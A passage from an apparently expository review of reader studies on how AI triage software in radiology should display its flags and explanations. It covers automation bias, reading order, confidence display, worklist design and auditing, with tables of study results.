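| Time until the eyes first reached the lesion | 1.3 seconds shorter (0.5 to 2.1) |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 1.3 seconds longer (0.6 to 1.9) |
| Total reading time | 4.9 seconds longer (3.3 to 6.5) |
| Share of the lungs covered by the gaze | 10.5 points larger (8.6 to 12.4) |

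The radiologists therefore reached the lesion sooner but took longer over the X-ray as a whole. They spent 1.3 of the extra 4.9 seconds on the lesion and the rest elsewhere, apparently searching more of the lungs. This eases the concern that a box makes radiologists stop searching. By contrast, in a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which Matsumoto and colleagues cite for comparison, radiologists with AI support also looked longer at the lesions but covered less of the breast.

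All three radiologists read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. By the second session they had practised on 180 X-rays and might have remembered some, so they would probably have read faster anyway. Practice may explain part or all of the 4.9-second difference, and some of the wider search. The finding that they found the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes is more trustworthy, because practice should have made them quicker in the session without boxes.

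The individual readers' accuracy figures are more troubling than the averages. Each cell shows the share of X-rays the radiologist read correctly without boxes, then with them.

| X-rays | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 with a nodule and a correct box | 69.8% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 99.0% | 63.5% → 85.4% |
| 12 with a nodule and no box at all | 58.3% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 16.7% | 41.7% → 58.3% |
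| 12 normal, with a false box | 100% → 91.7% | 58.3% → 16.7% | 100% → 83.3% |
| 48 normal, without a box | 93.8% → 72.9% | 64.6% → 97.9% | 95.8% → 87.5% |

Every reader found more nodules when the box was correct. But Reader 2 seems to have followed the software almost completely. With the boxes switched on, this radiologist found two of the 12 nodules that the software missed, compared with eight of 12 without them. Readers 1 and 3 rejected most of the false boxes.

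These two readers did worse, however, on normal X-rays that had no box, where Reader 1's correct answers fell from 45 of 48 to 35. No mark on the image can have caused this. Working with boxes may have made them more suspicious of every X-ray, or they may have been more cautious in their first session. The fixed order of the sessions makes it impossible to tell which. The table shows that such changes can happen, but three readers and groups of 12 X-rays are too small a sample to estimate how often.

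### Explanations in words

Language models can now write short explanations of why they suggest a finding. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared such explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays. Every display showed one finding suggested by the software, such as pneumonia, with either no explanation, a Grad-CAM heat map, a generated sentence describing the evidence, or both the map and the sentence.

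One classifier made all the suggestions, which were right for 70% of the X-rays, but the participants believed they were working with four different AI programs. Each participant saw the displays in a random order, which avoids the main weakness of the eye-tracking experiment.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy with the sentence alone was 7.3 points lower than with both explanations and 6.2 points lower than with the map alone. Participants also agreed with the software more often when it gave only a sentence (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% for the other displays). Kayser and colleagues suggest that fluent, assertive language makes people trust the software too much.

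The Grad-CAM heat maps were coarse, as is usual for the method, with a grid of seven by seven cells. Sharper maps might have helped readers more, or misled them more when the suggestion was wrong.

These results may differ from those of Tang and colleagues, whose radiologists did best with text, because the two studies used different kinds of text. Tang and colleagues' software named the finding. All four of Kayser and colleagues' displays also named the finding, and the sentence added an argument for it. Both results are compatible with the view that naming a finding is useful but adding an argument for it is risky. The readers differed as well, since radiologists know better than students what evidence a nodule or pneumonia should leave on an X-ray.

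A larger experiment with radiologists gives a more favourable picture of written arguments. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis. One group had no help, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old:

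- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with a short justification for each, in about 209 words.
- The chain-of-thought explanation reasoned step by step towards one diagnosis, in about 189 words.

| Group | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help |
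|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the 24 radiologists without help. It also did 7.2 points better than the standard group and 9.7 points better than the differential group.

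Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning lets a radiologist spot where the model went wrong. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought, 30.6% with the standard output and 80.0% with the differential diagnosis. They did just as well with the standard output, which had almost no reasoning, so these figures suggest that the differential diagnosis was unusually harmful, not that a chain of thought helps people reject errors.

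A simpler explanation is that the chain-of-thought group had better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the chain-of-thought prompt, compared with 15 for the standard output and 13 for the first item in the differential diagnosis. The chain-of-thought group still came out ahead in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it no longer had a significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without help.

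The second check excludes the cases where the outputs differed most, so it may also discard some of the real effect. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence for choosing a good prompt than for displaying the reasoning. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, just as the commercial program in Hong and colleagues' experiment was more sensitive than the readers in that study. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

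These explanations would also be too long for a busy worklist. At 240 words a minute, 189 words take 47 seconds to read. In Singapore, Sridharan and colleagues found that radiologists using the AI reporting tool needed a median of 32 seconds to open a chest X-ray, read it and finish the report.

### Preference and performance

Five of the six experiments asked readers what they thought of the displays. A hospital that chose by popularity would often have chosen badly.

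| Readers | Display they rated best | Display with the best results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trainee radiologists | Outline and heat map together (3 of 5) | The same |
| 10 radiologists | Text, score and overlay (8 of 10) | Text alone |
| 85 doctors and students | Sentence alone, by average rank | None overall, but the sentence alone did worst when the software was wrong |
| 220 physicians | No significant difference in rated usefulness | Boxes, when the advice was right |
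| 101 radiologists | Similar ratings for all three | Chain of thought |

The clearest conflict between what readers prefer and what helps them is in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where eight of ten radiologists preferred a display that did not improve their performance. In Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans*, Tang warns against designing a display based only on what users like.

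In Kayser and colleagues' survey, participants thought the program with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with sentences, though the two were equally accurate by design. They were judging the software by how convincing its explanation was. On average, they ranked heat maps slightly below no explanation. Readers in normal practice seldom learn which diagnoses were wrong, so experience with a display may not correct a mistaken impression of the software's accuracy.

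The one case of agreement, among Hong and colleagues' trainees, is weak support for relying on preference. Only five people voted, and one of them preferred the outline, which had the lowest sensitivity. The trainees also rated the combined display the most tiring to look at. This fatigue could matter in a long session, but an experiment that measures accuracy on each X-ray separately would not detect its effect.

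Preferences also vary between groups. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heat map, while 69% of radiologists preferred a greyscale one. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted overlays that they could switch on and off. Such preferences are worth knowing before an installation because they are a good guide to what will annoy people, but they don't reliably indicate what will help them find a nodule.

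### Where the experiments agree

The quality of the advice mattered far more than its format. Showing the 220 physicians boxes instead of comparison images raised their accuracy by at most 7.5 points, while giving them wrong advice instead of right advice lowered it by about 60 points with comparison images and 70 with boxes. Sensitivity varied by 3.3 points across Hong and colleagues' three displays. A hospital with a limited budget would probably gain more from software that makes fewer errors than from software that displays the same output better.

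Readers also tended to take longer when they were shown more. Kayser and colleagues' participants spent 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a sentence and 43.1 with both. Physicians spent about four seconds longer on a comparison image than on a box. The radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment were slower with boxes than without, though practice may have contributed.

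This evidence does not support the idea that a mark lets radiologists check flags faster. The earlier example assumed that an explanation cuts the time to check a flag from two minutes to 30 seconds. That could still be true for a long CT scan, where finding one small clot means scrolling through hundreds of slices. The five experiments with reading times or fuller displays are little help in judging this, because those that compared marks on images used X-rays, which a reader can take in almost at once.

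More information did not reliably produce better decisions. The fullest display had the highest sensitivity in Hong and colleagues' experiment, but it had no measurable benefit in Tang and colleagues' and no significant overall benefit in Kayser and colleagues'. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the longest output, a list of five diagnoses, helped least. The content of the extra material seems to matter more than the amount.

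Averages also hid large differences between readers. Shown the same boxes, one radiologist became nearly dependent on the software, while two others were fairly resistant to its false marks. Stating a confidence with the boxes made them useful to emergency physicians but made no clear difference to radiologists. Manufacturers should report results for each reader, or at least each speciality, because a display that works well on average may still be unsafe for some users.

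### No trial inside a prioritised worklist

A PubMed search found no trial that gave clinicians the same prioritised worklist with different explanation formats, though other search terms might find one. The studies usually cited in this field measure other effects. For example, El Rai and colleagues cite a hospital where software cut the median time to detect bleeding in the skull from 512 to 19 minutes. That result depends on the order of the list and does not measure the effect of what was on the screen.

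Sridharan and colleagues' study in Singapore comes closest, because its eight radiologists saw heat maps while working through a reordered list. But they all saw the same display, so it can't compare a heat map with a box.

The single-image experiments leave several things about worklists unknown. The first is how a format performs when most flags are wrong. Abnormal images made up 65% of Hong and colleagues' set, 58% of Tang and colleagues' and 67% of Matsumoto and colleagues'. In the experiments where researchers set the quality of the advice, it was right 70% to 80% of the time. A radiologist whose flags are right one time in six will soon expect false alarms, and may start to ignore a mark that readers in an experiment took seriously.

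A radiologist who opens a flagged case at the top of the worklist already has reason to suspect that something is wrong before seeing the box on the image. In a reader study, the cases come in random order, so the box is the only hint. The box might have a smaller effect on a worklist, because the reader is already alert, or a larger one, because the position and the box appear to confirm each other even though both come from the same software.

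In a sorted worklist, a radiologist reads the flagged scans first and then a long stretch of unflagged ones, some of which contain findings that the software missed. Reader 2's results in the eye-tracking experiment suggest that an unmarked image can be dangerous for someone who relies on marks. Experiments that present cases in random order also can't show whether this danger increases towards the end of a sorted list.

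On a worklist, unlike in an experiment, extra reading time on one case also delays the patients behind it. These delays are likely to be small. If ten flagged cases are waiting and a box adds 4.9 seconds to each, the tenth patient waits 44 seconds longer. The Chicago hospital's triage software saved an average of 22 minutes during working hours, so a slower display would hardly affect the benefit of reordering. A display that led radiologists to dismiss true flags would do much more damage.

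None of the six experiments tested an explanation of the worklist order either. Readers had to decide what an image showed and were not asked why it came before another. The reason line described earlier is therefore untested. Tang and colleagues' result is mildly encouraging for it, since text naming the finding was the only display that improved their radiologists' performance.

A trial could fill these gaps by keeping the order of the list fixed and choosing the format at random for each case. Measuring accuracy would require a large trial. Suppose radiologists confirm 68.2% of true flags with one format and 71.5% with another, the difference that Hong and colleagues found. Detecting this difference with the usual 80% power would take about 3,000 true flags per format if each format were tested on different patients. At the earlier example's rate of 18 true flags per 1,000 scans, that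 means about 168,000 scans per format. Radiologists at the Singapore hospital reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year, so comparing two formats would take the whole department more than two years.

A trial that measured reading time would need far fewer scans than one that measured accuracy, because every flagged case provides a measurement, whether the flag is right or wrong. A hospital could run such a trial in weeks. With the radiologists' consent, it could also insert a known set of true and false flags into the list. This would make the number of scans needed to compare accuracy feasible, while keeping the order, the interruptions and the long run of unmarked cases that reader studies leave out.

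## How explanations affect reviewers when the AI is wrong

When triage software wrongly flags a case, it often marks the suspicious area, so the radiologist can look there and recognise, for example, a skin fold. It usually leaves no mark on a case it misses, and that case may also wait longer than it would have without the software.

Automation bias can make either error worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users of automated systems both overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. In a 2024 statement, radiology societies from several countries call the first an error of omission and the second an error of commission (Brady, Allen and colleagues, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*). In the earlier experiment with boxes and comparison images, physicians were right only about a quarter of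 the time when the advice was wrong.

### Wrong labels on 12 chest X-rays

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured both errors in the same readers. Six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the whole set four times, with at least a month between sessions:

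- without AI
- with the label "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each X-ray, which the researchers said would stay in the patient's file
- with the same labels, which the researchers said they would delete
- with labels that would stay in the file, plus a box around the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal".

A member of the research team chose all the labels and used the same ones in each session, but the radiologists believed that they were testing several AI programs. The labels were right for 78 X-rays and wrong for 12. Of those 12, four showed cancer but were labelled normal, and eight were cancer-free but were labelled abnormal. The table covers only these 12 X-rays and gives 95% confidence intervals.

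| Session | Cancers missed when labelled "Normal" | False alarms when labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4 to 16.0) | 51.4% (19.4 to 82.3) |
| Label, kept | 33.0% (21.5 to 46.9) | 86.0% (67.5 to 94.8) |
| Label, deleted | 26.7% (17.7 to 38.1) | 80.5% (59.0 to 92.2) |
| Label and box, kept | 20.7% (9.4 to 39.6) | 80.5% (52.7 to 93.8) |

Both types of error were more common in every session with AI than in the session without it. All the increases were statistically significant except the one in false alarms with boxes (p = 0.052). Practice is an unlikely cause, because the session without AI came first and practice should have reduced errors in the later sessions.

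The two errors would occur at very different rates in a worklist. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the software raised 98 false flags and missed two patients. If radiologists erred at the rates found for a kept label without a box, the false flags would lead to about 34 extra follow-up scans, and the software's misses would lead radiologists to overlook 0.6 more patients. These counts are only illustrative because the rates come from 12 hand-picked X-rays, and they don't reflect that an overlooked emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

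The experiment may overstate the danger of the AI missing a cancer, because it displayed the word "Normal" on those cases, whereas much triage software displays nothing on an unflagged case. A blank is probably less persuasive, at least until radiologists learn to read it as "normal".

### Did the boxes help?

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that boxes reduced both kinds of error. The fair comparison is between the two sessions with kept labels, one with boxes and one without. With boxes, misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) and false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5%, though the difference in false alarms could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

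The fall in misses is odd because the four cancers labelled "Normal" had no box, so the radiologists saw the same thing on those X-rays in both sessions. If the boxes helped, they must have done so by changing how the radiologists read the rest of the set.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that this happened because the boxes reduced cognitive load. A box narrows the area that a radiologist has to search on an abnormal X-ray, which could leave more energy to examine the supposedly normal ones carefully.

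But the session with boxes always came last. The researchers chose this order because a box shows where a lesion is, which could have affected any later session. By then, the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time. They had more practice, and they had already seen the same four wrong "Normal" labels twice, so they may have become more sceptical of them. The average gap between sessions was almost four months, which makes it unlikely that they remembered many individual X-rays but doesn't rule out effects from practice or scepticism.

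The sample was also very small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. The other five each read four missed cancers per session, or 20 readings in total, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. A p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after a strict correction for even two comparisons.

The eye-tracking experiment described earlier gives the cognitive-load explanation little support, because one of its three radiologists found far fewer of the unmarked nodules with boxes on. However, its sessions also ran in a fixed order. A trial that assigned labels and boxes to separate groups of readers could settle the question. Until then, a hospital should not count on boxes to protect patients whose scans have no boxes.

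### Keeping or deleting the AI result

When the radiologists believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, they raised false alarms on 86.0% of the wrongly labelled X-rays, compared with 80.5% when they believed the researchers would delete it (p = 0.03). Misses were also more common when they believed the result would be kept, but not significantly so (p = 0.13). Some radiologists did the "keep" session first and others the "delete" session, so practice is less likely to explain these results. The difference in false alarms is only about two in 40 readings.

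Bernstein and colleagues attribute the effect to radiologists being less willing to disagree with AI when the disagreement is recorded. The participants knew that no lawsuit could follow from an experiment, so the effect may be stronger in a hospital.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the worry about legal liability is reasonable. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that AI hurt the radiologist's defence when it found an abnormality the radiologist missed. When both the AI and the radiologist missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but that share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

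Deleting AI results would remove some of the pressure to agree with the AI, but it would also destroy evidence the hospital needs for checking its software. Keeping the results, along with the software's error rates, is probably better. The juror experiments support this only indirectly, since they measured blame rather than how radiologists read images.

### Experience and false marks

Experience protected radiologists against the AI's errors much better than boxes did in a study of cerebral aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without a commercial program that outlines suspected aneurysms. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a harmless loop or widening of an artery. When using the program, the radiologists looked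 at its marks before the original images.

The three inexperienced readers had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. The moderately experienced readers were qualified radiologists, and the very experienced ones were qualified neuroradiologists. Each cell shows the result without AI, then with AI.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False marks rated "certainly no aneurysm" | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
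| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for false marks | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Real aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Average reading time | 228 → 164 seconds | 157 → 126 seconds | 154 → 118 seconds |

The inexperienced readers gained most from the software and were also the only group that false marks influenced significantly. Restricting the software to senior staff to avoid this harm would also lose the benefit, because senior staff found nearly all the aneurysms without it.

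The experiments on chest X-rays gave little reason to think that marks save time, but in this study all three groups read scans of many slices faster with marks, even though half of the scans had a false mark. The study compared software with no software, so it doesn't establish how much of the saving came from the marks themselves.

Very experienced readers are not always so resistant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested category of suspicion for each mammogram. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experts may resist a false aneurysm mark better because it points to a particular artery, which they can inspect and dismiss, while a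 category gives them nothing specific to inspect. However, the tasks also differ in many other ways.

Reviewers can reject a mark most easily when the marked finding is plainly harmless. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that either an AI program or another radiologist had already marked with boxes. The four radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's false boxes around large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those around benign masses.

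Time pressure can make the errors caused by wrong AI advice larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in microscope images, first alone and then with AI. They found that wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not raise that rate, but it moved the resulting estimates further from the truth. Participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI. The 7% doesn't transfer to flags because the task was to estimate a number, but the effect of time pressure is a reason to test triage displays at a realistic pace.

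### Heat maps from a biased model

A faithful heat map should reveal when a model relies on the wrong evidence. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would act on that information. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists. They used each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing failure.

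The participants first judged two cases without AI, then six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. For the biased model, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

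| AI shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The changes are measured from a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. With the biased model, heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that heat maps help against bias, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

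The maps for pneumonia highlighted the collarbones and spine, which should have made anyone suspicious, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Radiologists may do better because they look at X-rays all day, but this needs to be tested. The result also fits Ghassemi's view that explanations are better suited to auditing a model than to justifying individual decisions.

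### Cases without a mark

None of these explanations gives a radiologist anything to question when the software misses a finding. There is also less evidence on misses. The aneurysm study did not test misses, but many of its readers assumed that a commercial program must be highly sensitive and worried little about what it might miss.

Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that did test readers on cancers the software had failed to mark. For these cancers, 46% of readings without the software were correct, compared with 21% of readings with it. The two groups had different readers, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

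In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%), counting errors by AI and human first readers together. With so few missed cancers, that difference could be chance. In the researchers' analysis, the second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after an AI error as after an equivalent human one, mainly because they rejected the AI's false boxes. Their extra scrutiny therefore went mostly to images that the AI had marked.

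A hospital could check its own radiologists by occasionally inserting a few known AI misses among the unflagged cases and measuring how many they find.

### Reading first and seeing the AI second

The most obvious remedy is to have radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The table covers the findings on which radiologists normally agree.

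| | AI shown immediately | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| False alarms when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| Misses when the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |

Reading the image first weakened the AI's influence whether the AI was right or wrong. Accuracy was four points higher when the advice was wrong and two points lower when it was right, but the groups were too small to establish differences of this size. If the differences are real, reading first improves overall accuracy only when more than a third of the advice is wrong. In many worklists, that is true of the flagged cases but not the unflagged ones.

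The radiologists who read first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the judgements in which they disagreed with the AI. This protects correct readings from bad advice, but good advice also comes too late to help. The two groups' median reading times differed by only 13 seconds, so reading first did not clearly slow the radiologists down. However, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several studies in which seeing the AI's results from the start was faster, with minimally poorer performance.

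Having clinicians read the image before they see the AI's output doesn't remove the problem either. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 94 radiographers and students judge X-rays of the arm and hand, then see a heat map and finally the AI's diagnosis. This feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. All the participants read the X-rays first, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's feedback first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainees reading mammograms, some participants kept their diagnosis after seeing the AI's output but changed how confident they were. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

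Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may have a legal advantage. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, points out that nobody knows whether reading first helps when the AI also misses the bleed.

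Triage software can only partly apply this remedy. It can hide the box until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, but the radiologist already knows from the case's place at the top of the list that the software found something.

### Showing uncertainty

Brady and colleagues recommend giving radiologists the software's confidence levels and training them on when it tends to fail. The reader experiments described earlier give mixed support for showing a score. A stronger measure is to hide doubtful predictions, which researchers call selective prediction.

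In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and a task much like the one in their 2023 experiment. The software hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed "the model defers to you" instead. Its other predictions for the same patient stayed visible. For the conditions whose predictions were hidden, the table shows treatment decisions with those predictions hidden, with every prediction visible, and without AI.

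| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left without a treatment they needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians apparently took "the model defers to you" as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible predictions came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely.

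Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the group that had used such software also contained more physicians, so it is unclear whether training would solve the problem.

In a worklist, hiding a doubtful flag would remove the case's higher position in the list as well as the mark on the image. For a low-confidence finding, the software could still move the case up and display "possible haemorrhage, uncertain" instead of a box.

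### Saying what a blank image means

A scan without a mark can mean that the software found nothing, that it failed to run, or that it does not look for the finding in question, and a radiologist should not have to guess which. Failures can be common. In the trial with high-street optometrists, the Moorfields system could process scans from only about half of the participants.

| Situation | Possible message |
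|---|---|
| The software ran and flagged nothing | "Checked for collapsed lung: not flagged" |
| The software does not look for a finding | "Nodules and fractures not checked" |
| The software did not process the scan | "Not analysed: image missing" |

No experiment described here compared such messages with showing no message, and the closest evidence is mixed. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, telling second readers whether the first reader was AI or human raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%, so a short factual statement can make people more careful. But clinicians misread another short factual statement, "the model defers to you".

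"Not analysed" could have the same effect, so its wording needs testing on cases that contain a finding. The list of unchecked findings should also be short and specific to the type of scan, because radiologists will soon stop reading a long disclaimer that appears on every image.

The order of the worklist can provide some protection regardless of how anyone reads a message. If the software fails to process a scan, the worklist could place it by arrival time among all the cases instead of behind every flagged one. The patient would then wait about as long as they would without triage.

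## Showing explanations in daily work and auditing them

A radiologist sees the output of triage software on two screens. The worklist has one row per case, with room for a flag and a few words. The image viewer has room for an overlay, but the overlay covers part of the image. The table lists suggested content for each screen.

| Item | What to show | When | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
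| Reason line in the worklist | Finding, urgency class, waiting time | As soon as the result arrives | A button that restores the order of arrival |
| Status in the worklist | "Analysis pending" or "not analysed" | Until a result arrives | Stays on |
| Overlay in the viewer | One mark per finding, labelled with its name | After a first look at the unmarked image | One key that hides all AI output |
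| Details in the viewer | Confidence, local accuracy, common errors | When the radiologist clicks on the finding | Closed by default |

In the United States, the overlay has to come from a product cleared for detection, because triage software may not mark images.

### The worklist

In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried out both screens with 13 radiologists at seven hospitals and clinics in Denmark and Kenya. Over 19 sessions, the radiologists worked with mock-ups and prototypes with a worklist and a viewer, and said what would be useful in their own departments.

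The clinicians wanted prioritisation only where the list is long. One radiologist at a busy Kenyan hospital would value it with 100 X-rays waiting but not with five, because even the last of those would be opened within 20 minutes. This fits the Chicago results, where reordering saved time only during working hours. A department could therefore always show the reason line but let the software reorder cases only when the queue passes a certain length.

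They also objected to moving up findings that the patient's doctors already know about. The prototype flagged one X-ray for three findings, including a collapsed lung, which can be fatal. A radiologist pointed out that the collapse was smaller than the week before and the patient was already being treated. The prototype could not detect this because it had no access to earlier images or records. If the software can read earlier reports, a reason line could add "new" or "known since Tuesday". Moving every known finding down the list would be risky, though, because a collapsed lung can get worse during treatment. Software that can't compare the current image with the earlier one should leave such a case in order of arrival.

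Zając and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the thresholds. Their participants would lower the threshold for a collapsed lung, accepting more false alarms, and raise it for scarring. One participant would lower the threshold on Fridays so that no critical case waited over the weekend, when fewer staff are working. A senior radiologist wanted each person to choose, since not everyone needs the same help.

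Personal thresholds make sense in the viewer but not in a shared worklist, where one radiologist's setting would change the order for everyone else. The department should set the thresholds that determine the order, within the range the manufacturer allows, and record every change. Participants also found the thresholds hard to choose, even when the prototype estimated the number of false alarms. They wanted to see how many cases a setting missed or overcalled in practice, which an audit can measure.

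### Several programs with different meanings of "urgent"

Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT that several programs have analysed. One writes its findings into the archive, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and a third needs a separate login. Each uses its own definition of "urgent", and the results arrive at different points during the reading. Lior Eshel told the magazine that this happens regularly. His company sells a platform for combining such outputs, but the problem is real, because manufacturers don't have to agree on what "urgent" means.

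The department can solve much of this by translating every program's output into its own urgency classes. Suppose three programs have analysed one chest CT:

| Program's output | Line in the department's worklist |
|---|---|
| Embolism program: "positive" | Possible pulmonary embolism, critical |
| Nodule program: risk score 82 of 100 | Probable nodule, urgent |
| Fracture program: "high priority" | Possible rib fracture, non-urgent |

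The worklist ranks the scan as critical and displays "Possible pulmonary embolism, critical; also nodule, rib fracture" in its row. Without the translation, a patient with a broken rib labelled "high priority" could be placed ahead of one with a clot in the lung. Scores of 82 from two different programs also can't be compared unless both programs are calibrated.

Departments also need a rule for late results. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US practice. Their software draws overlays on head CTs with suspected bleeding. In the comments, seven complained that its output was late or missing when they dictated the report. Five raised legal worries, including results that appear after the radiologist has signed. The software should therefore record when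 each result became visible. If a flag arrives after the report, it should go to the radiologist as a new alert, because a mark added silently to the file would look as if it had always been there.

### The image viewer

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who use AI on chest X-rays every day. Several said they look at the original X-ray and form an opinion before checking the AI's output, then go back to any area where the two disagree. The viewer can support this routine by opening every case without the AI's marks.

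They wanted to switch the overlay on and off with one click, see the marked image at the same size as the original, and have each highlighted area labelled with the name of its finding. They didn't want the screen to fill up with text or with a separate heat map for every tiny finding.

The study also interviewed ten AI developers, most of them at universities. One pointed out that an extra click becomes 100 extra clicks for someone who does the task 100 times.

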